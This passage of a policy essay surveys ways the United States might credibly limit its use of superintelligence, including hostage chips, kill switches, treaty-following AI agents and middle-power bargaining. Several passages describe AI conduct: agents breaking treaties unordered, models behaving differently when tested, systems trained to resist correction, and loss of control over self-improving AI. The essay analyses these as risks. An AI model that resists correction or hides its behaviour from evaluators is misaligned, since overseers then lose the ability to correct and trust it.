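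The host could count the chips, and a rival could send inspectors to check, but it would be much harder to show that the United States did not have enough chips elsewhere to manage without them. Washington could try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack. A host allied with the United States might not dare to destroy them, and a hostile one might seize them on a pretext.

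A deposit that looks enormous today might also be trivial to a country that superintelligence had made many times richer. Patell and Guest speculate that the United States could instead deposit things AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical objects. But the threat of losing an object like the original Declaration of Independence seems unlikely to deter a government bent on world domination.

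Automatic degradation would not need a host. If sensors detected an American first strike, a mechanism would lock or destroy some American assets, perhaps by cutting the power to military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any participant could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

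The United States could get around automatic degradation by building new AI systems or data centres not connected to the mechanism. A rival might fake an American attack to trigger the mechanism. An override would protect against false alarms, but a government planning a real attack could use it too. Rivals would need to inspect the mechanism closely enough to trust it without learning how to trigger it.

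### Weapons and chips with built-in limits

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons designed so that they can be used only for defence. Nuclear weapons already have locks that stop officers from launching them without authorisation, but these locks don't restrain the government.

The main difficulty is making a weapon detect an attack reliably. Its owner could unlock it with false data, or an enemy could hide a real attack so that it stayed locked. A limit based on location would be simpler, because the weapon would need to detect only where it was. A missile could, for example, disable itself on entering China's airspace. Rivals would have to examine such weapons, make sure that nobody had altered them, and check that they made up most of the American arsenal. The United States could evade the limit by secretly building ordinary missiles.

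Offering to share a defence could make it less threatening, but only if the other side believes the offer. At Reykjavik in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share his planned missile defences with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev doubted the offer, replying that the Americans would not even share milking machines.

Engineers could also build limits into AI chips to stop the chips from running systems with certain dangerous abilities. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 estimate that one flexible version of these limits might take several years to develop. The United States could get around the limits by making chips without them, so rivals would have to monitor chip factories as well as data centres. Even perfect limits might not achieve much, because an AI system that could not design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that human engineers could turn into weapons.

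### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

AI companies already publish specifications that describe how they want their models to behave. Patell and Guest suggest that these could require models to respect other countries' sovereignty. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) similarly propose AI agents that obey their government unless an order would violate a chosen treaty. They adapt the idea from law-following AI, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call a "plausibly desirable" technology in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

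Suppose an official tells a treaty-following agent to shut down a foreign port's computers. Before acting, the agent would look for treaty articles that might apply and work out what they could mean. If the text was unclear, it might consult other international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the shutdown was to breach the treaty. If the risk was higher than the treaty allowed, the agent would refuse.

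This would matter most if AI agents took over much of the work of armies and spy agencies. A human officer may refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that an agent loyal only to its government would be much less likely to do either, and they cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. Such an agent might also break a treaty without being ordered to, if it calculated that its government would benefit, and other countries could not tell whether anybody had ordered the breach.

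Current models are not ready for this role. In a 2025 international law competition for students, AI-written arguments received average to superior scores, but the judges found their legal analysis weak. The law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of customary international law without having used that method to reach their own answers. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the assumption that an agent can reflect on a legal problem and then decide to refuse.

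Making AI agents better at legal reasoning would not settle every dispute about what the law permits. When the United States backed the Contras, it claimed that the UN Charter allowed this as a defence of El Salvador. An agent that accepted this claim could have helped to mine Nicaragua's harbours. A tribunal could give agents a common interpretation, but only if the United States agreed to let the tribunal's rulings control American agents.

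The United States could also undo the training, because anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. If the treaty covered only some departments, officials could pass a forbidden task to a department it didn't cover. Governments could publish the specifications and hidden instructions their agents receive, but rivals would still need to verify that the agents in use matched them.

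Developers could make the limit last by training each AI system to refuse to help build a successor that lacks it. Patell and Guest warn that this would probably mean deliberately making AI systems harder to correct, although many researchers think people must be able to correct them to prevent accidents. A government could also use the method to lock in a bad rule. A guarantee strong enough to bind the United States might therefore create a greater danger than it removes.

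### Can rivals do without trust?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them." They say an American assurance would not comfort Russia. They prefer the threat of sabotage, which they expect to give states a reason to accept inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that no government would stake its survival on an American promise alone. But in the example, the alarmed rival holds back even though it still sees a 35% chance that the United States would use its advantage. Patell and Guest also object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether the United States could build trust deliberately. A government could combine the two approaches. For instance, if the United States placed chips in a foreign country, others would have a way to disable American AI without firing a missile.

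Hendrycks and Khoja also argue, and this is harder to answer, that if AI systems started designing their own successors with little human supervision, the developer might lose control of them, which would endanger even America's allies. A promise about how Washington would use superintelligence offers no protection if Washington does not control it. A rival that feared an accident could have reason to attack the United States even if it completely trusted American intentions.

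### Bargaining while America still needs its allies

Countries such as Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons and little chance of sabotaging an American AI project without ruinous consequences. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that such middle powers bargain with the United States while it still needs their help against China. They would help it win and ask for something in return, whereas Conjecture and ControlAI want them to oppose both superpowers.

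They would first ask for access to the best American models on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. In exchange, they could host data centres, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this threat is far outside what politicians would consider today. Taiwan's threat would be especially hard to believe because it depends on American weapons.

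An agreement on access might also collapse once the United States no longer needed its partners. Suppose the United States would lose 20 units of value by granting access and 40 by losing allied chips, so it has a reason to grant access. If it learns to make the chips itself and the second loss falls to 10, it has a reason to stop. Forethought proposes installing kill switches that would let the allies disable American data centres if they lost access. Withdrawal would then still harm the United States after it stopped needing allied chips, as long as it could not remove the switches.

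If the allies fell too far behind anyway, they would want a superintelligence that refused to help the United States crush them. Forethought sees an optimistic case for this, in which the United States could still grow rich and protect itself, and would give up only the ability to seize control of other countries, which it may not want. In return, those countries would cooperate with it and leave its data centres alone.

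Forethought also gives the main objection to its own plan. The guarantee would fully bind the United States only if the government could not retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one or send soldiers to destroy its data centres. Americans would have to hand over military and political power to the AI permanently. Other countries would have to check how the AI was trained and also judge whether people could still defeat it if they tried. Forethought compares that judgement to predicting who would win a civil war.

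Patell and Guest also warn that if the United States could make truly binding promises, other countries might use threats to extract unreasonable ones. The United States might then prefer not to develop the means of making binding promises.

Forethought expects the middle powers to lose leverage as the American lead grows, so it wants them to start with smaller requests. They could ask to see the specifications of the powerful AI models the American government uses, and press for military AI that obeys international law. The United States could reverse either concession later.
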